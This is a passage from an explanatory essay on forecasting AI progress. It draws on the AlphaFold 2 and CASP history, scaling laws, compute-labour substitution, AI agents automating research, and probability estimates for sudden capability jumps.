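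The third assumption failed for structures, but accuracy still rose. A forecaster who treated the archive's slow growth as a hard limit would have been too pessimistic, because new ideas reduced the number of structures the network needed. Ideas may not always make up for scarce data, since predictions for drug molecules still seem to suffer from a shortage of varied structures.

Ahdritz and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that extrapolating accuracy from the amount of training data can go badly wrong, even when the network's design stays the same. Increasing the training set from 1,000 protein chains to 10,000 raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each tenfold increase had continued to add 0.17, the full set of 132,000 chains would have given a perfect 1.00, but the network reached 0.83.

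### Why language models suit the method better

Language-model developers can train the same kind of network at many sizes and check whether its loss follows a predictable line. Such lines have held over many powers of ten, which is far better evidence than the incomplete records of five protein systems. Companies also spend heavily on general-purpose methods, which should make it harder for a newcomer to pull far ahead.

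Scaling-based forecasts predict loss, but people care about what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues cite an analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Some abilities appear suddenly, some get worse as models grow, and some get worse before they get better. Loss is a better guide when developers keep the training data fixed, because models with the same loss then tend to have the same abilities, even across different designs. Even then, a forecaster who knows a future model's loss may not know which abilities it will have.

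Estimates of algorithmic progress have a similar weakness, because much of the progress seems to have come from very few changes. Gundlach and colleagues tested many innovations in language models and found that most gave small gains that didn't depend on scale. Together these gains amounted to less than a factor of ten, or roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gains they could reconstruct came from two changes: the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and the switch from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's for dividing compute between parameters and data. The 88% figure depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments.

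Both changes become more valuable as compute grows. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an old method's excess loss falls as C^(−0.05), a new method's falls as C^(−0.06), and the two are equally good at one unit of compute. To match the new method at a budget of C, the old one needs C^1.2, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is C^0.2:

| Compute (units) | Gain from the new method |
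|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 1,000 | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 16 times |
| 10,000,000,000 | 100 times |

Measured algorithmic efficiency rises a hundredfold between the first row and the last, even though nobody has any new ideas in between. If budgets grew steadily, a plot of efficiency against time would show steady algorithmic progress. One discovery can therefore produce years of smooth improvement. A slowdown in compute would then also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecast that multiplies the two trends as if they were independent leaves this out. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured rate depends strongly on which older algorithm the researcher compares with.

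Zhao and Ren apply this to molecules. Rotating or shifting a molecule doesn't change its structure, so a network with this symmetry built in has six fewer dimensions to learn. In their theory, that raises one of the exponents by a fraction 6/(d − 6), where d is the number of dimensions without the symmetry. For 100 residues with three free coordinates each, this is about 2%. Real proteins have far fewer realistic degrees of freedom, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a small gain is compatible with Jumper's estimate that such symmetry accounted for two or three of AlphaFold 2's points.

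### How averaging hides jumps

Averaging many skills can also make sudden jumps look like smooth progress. Suppose an AI index averages scores on 100 skills, and each score rises 30 points in a single jump at a random time within ten years. About ten skills jump in a typical year, which raises the index by 3 points, give or take about 0.9 points due to chance. The index would climb fairly steadily, even though each skill improves in only one of the ten years.

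CASP measures a single skill, so AlphaFold 2's jump wasn't smoothed out by averaging across many skills. Trends in broad indices are therefore more reliable than trends in single benchmarks, but they don't rule out a sudden gain in one particular ability, such as hacking or designing pathogens.

The averaging works only if the jumps are mostly independent. A discovery that improves many skills at once should show up in the average. The best recent test is the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Scores rose faster, but there was no visible jump. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may be narrower than it looks, because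 such training works best on tasks like programming and mathematics where a computer can check the answer.

It can be hard to tell from a chart whether progress sped up or jumped once. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and dprkay (2026) redrew it with different groupings in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the points quite well. This is one reader's exercise on a chart with few points, but CASP's scores from 2016 to 2020 are ambiguous in the same way.

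### Whether labour can replace compute

The fourth assumption matters most once AI can do research. Companies could then run enormous numbers of AI researchers, but each would still need chips for experiments. Economists describe this with a formula in which L is research labour and K is compute, both relative to today's level:

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ). Davidson uses a ρ of −0.5, which gives an elasticity of 0.67. The 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* got 2.58 or about zero, depending on how it measured compute. With equal weights, as in the formula, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra compute would have these effects:

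| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2025 paper, compute measured directly | 35 times |
| 1 | A common middle case | 10 times |
| 0.67 | Davidson's choice | 3.3 times |
| About 0 | 2025 paper, near-frontier experiments | No change |

At Davidson's value, even unlimited labour would raise output only fourfold. The 2025 dispute is hard to settle because both of the paper's estimates use the same basic data but imply very different futures.

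Optimists expect clever researchers to learn more from small experiments, while sceptics think the important lessons come from large ones, which are limited by the supply of chips however fast an AI writes the code. Lourie and colleagues' results give the optimists some support. The team found scaling laws in networks with only 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. They also used small networks to decide where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its numbers in a stable range, a question the field had taken years to settle.

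But the small experiments showed no scaling law with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. The law became accurate only with 256. Extrapolating the loss to much larger networks also compounded small errors. Small tests seem good for choosing between two designs, but less good for predicting exactly how well the better one will do.

In protein structure prediction, people and compute were only partial substitutes. DeepMind's engineers found ways to save a lot of compute, but Anton and the volunteers' machines couldn't make up for a poor energy formula, and DeepMind beat a much larger number of academics whose groups each had little compute. This suggests an elasticity well below 2.58, but DeepMind had better engineers and organisation as well as more chips, so this case isn't enough to estimate it.

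### Buying ideas with compute

If laboratories can produce more ideas by running more experiments, a compute forecast could account for ideas after all, by tracking research compute instead of training compute and expecting discoveries roughly in proportion. Lourie and colleagues note that most of the cost of developing a model already comes from experiments rather than final training runs. AlphaFold 2 is consistent with this account if its design really did take hundreds of trials.

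AI agents now run some of these experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

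A rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is fast, but its effect on the pace of research may be modest so far. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most 1.85 times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller, because people must check the results and many research tasks take much longer than four hours. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to get wrong.

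Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

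Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two accounts may not conflict. Agents could be doing useful work that only keeps progress on its previous trend, as ideas become harder to find. Faster releases also don't prove that capabilities are improving faster.

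Benchmarks may make research agents look more capable than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A forecaster who feeds benchmark trends into a model like Davidson's could therefore date the start of the feedback loop too early.

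How much AI agents could have sped up a search like DeepMind's depends on whether engineers or chips were scarcer. At couteiral's prices, a trial lasting 3% of AlphaFold 2's full training costs about $2,400, the same as a day of AI use by the median OpenAI researcher. Agents could have brought AlphaFold 2 forward considerably if writing and checking code set the pace, but much less if the team was waiting for training runs to finish. The published evidence doesn't show which was the case.

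### Adding a chance of jumps

A simple repair is to forecast the usual trend and add some probability of a jump on top:

future score = present score + trend × time + jump, if one happens

In late 2018, just after AlphaFold 1 scored 58, a forecaster who extended the 2012–2016 pace of 5 points a year would have predicted 68 for 2020. With a typical forecasting error of 5 points, the chance of a score of 85 or more would have been about 0.03%. If the forecaster had counted no jumps in the 12 intervals so far but still allowed a 7% chance of one worth an extra 20 points, the average forecast would have risen by only 1.4 points, to 69.4, while the chance of 85 or more would have risen to about 5%. AlphaFold 2's score of 87 would still have been a surprise, but a much smaller one.

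The 7% comes from Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of a rare event from a short record:

chance next time = (times it happened + 1) / (opportunities + 2)

There were 13 intervals between the first CASP in 1994 and the 2020 round. If AlphaFold 2 was the only large jump, the chance per interval is now 2/15, or about 13%. Small changes in how the forecaster counts make a big difference:

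| What the forecaster counts | Chance per two years | Chance of at least one jump in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 only (1 in 13) | 13% | 47% |
| No jumps, measured against the recent trend (0 in 13) | 7% | 26% |
| 2016 and 2018, but not AlphaFold 2 (2 in 13) | 20% | 62% |
| AlphaFold 2, plus 34 years of chess without a jump (1 in 30) | 6% | 26% |
| Grace's average for large, robust jumps | 0.2% | 1% |

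Grace's average is much lower partly because it covers only clear jumps worth at least a century of progress. Even if the count were undisputed, one event in 13 intervals is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 36%. The rule also treats all the intervals as equally good evidence about the next one, although DeepMind competed in only the last two.

The 13% is also probably too high as a general rate, since people cite the protein case partly because it had a jump. Adding chess corrects for this only a little.

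These differences in rate affect forecast dates. Suppose the trend puts an AI milestone ten years away, and a jump would save four years, about what AlphaFold 2 saved against the 2012–2016 pace. At the rate in the top row, a jump has a 33% chance of coming soon enough to bring the milestone within six years. At Grace's rate the chance is 0.6%, though jumps that save only four years must be more common than the larger ones she counted.

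A forecast that allows for jumps but not stalls will give dates that are too early. Scores were roughly flat in five of CASP's 13 intervals, which by Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of a stall in the next one. That figure is even less reliable than the 13%, because the five flat intervals came in a row and probably had one cause. A forecaster would have done better to expect in 2010 that the stall would continue and to recognize in 2016 that it had ended.
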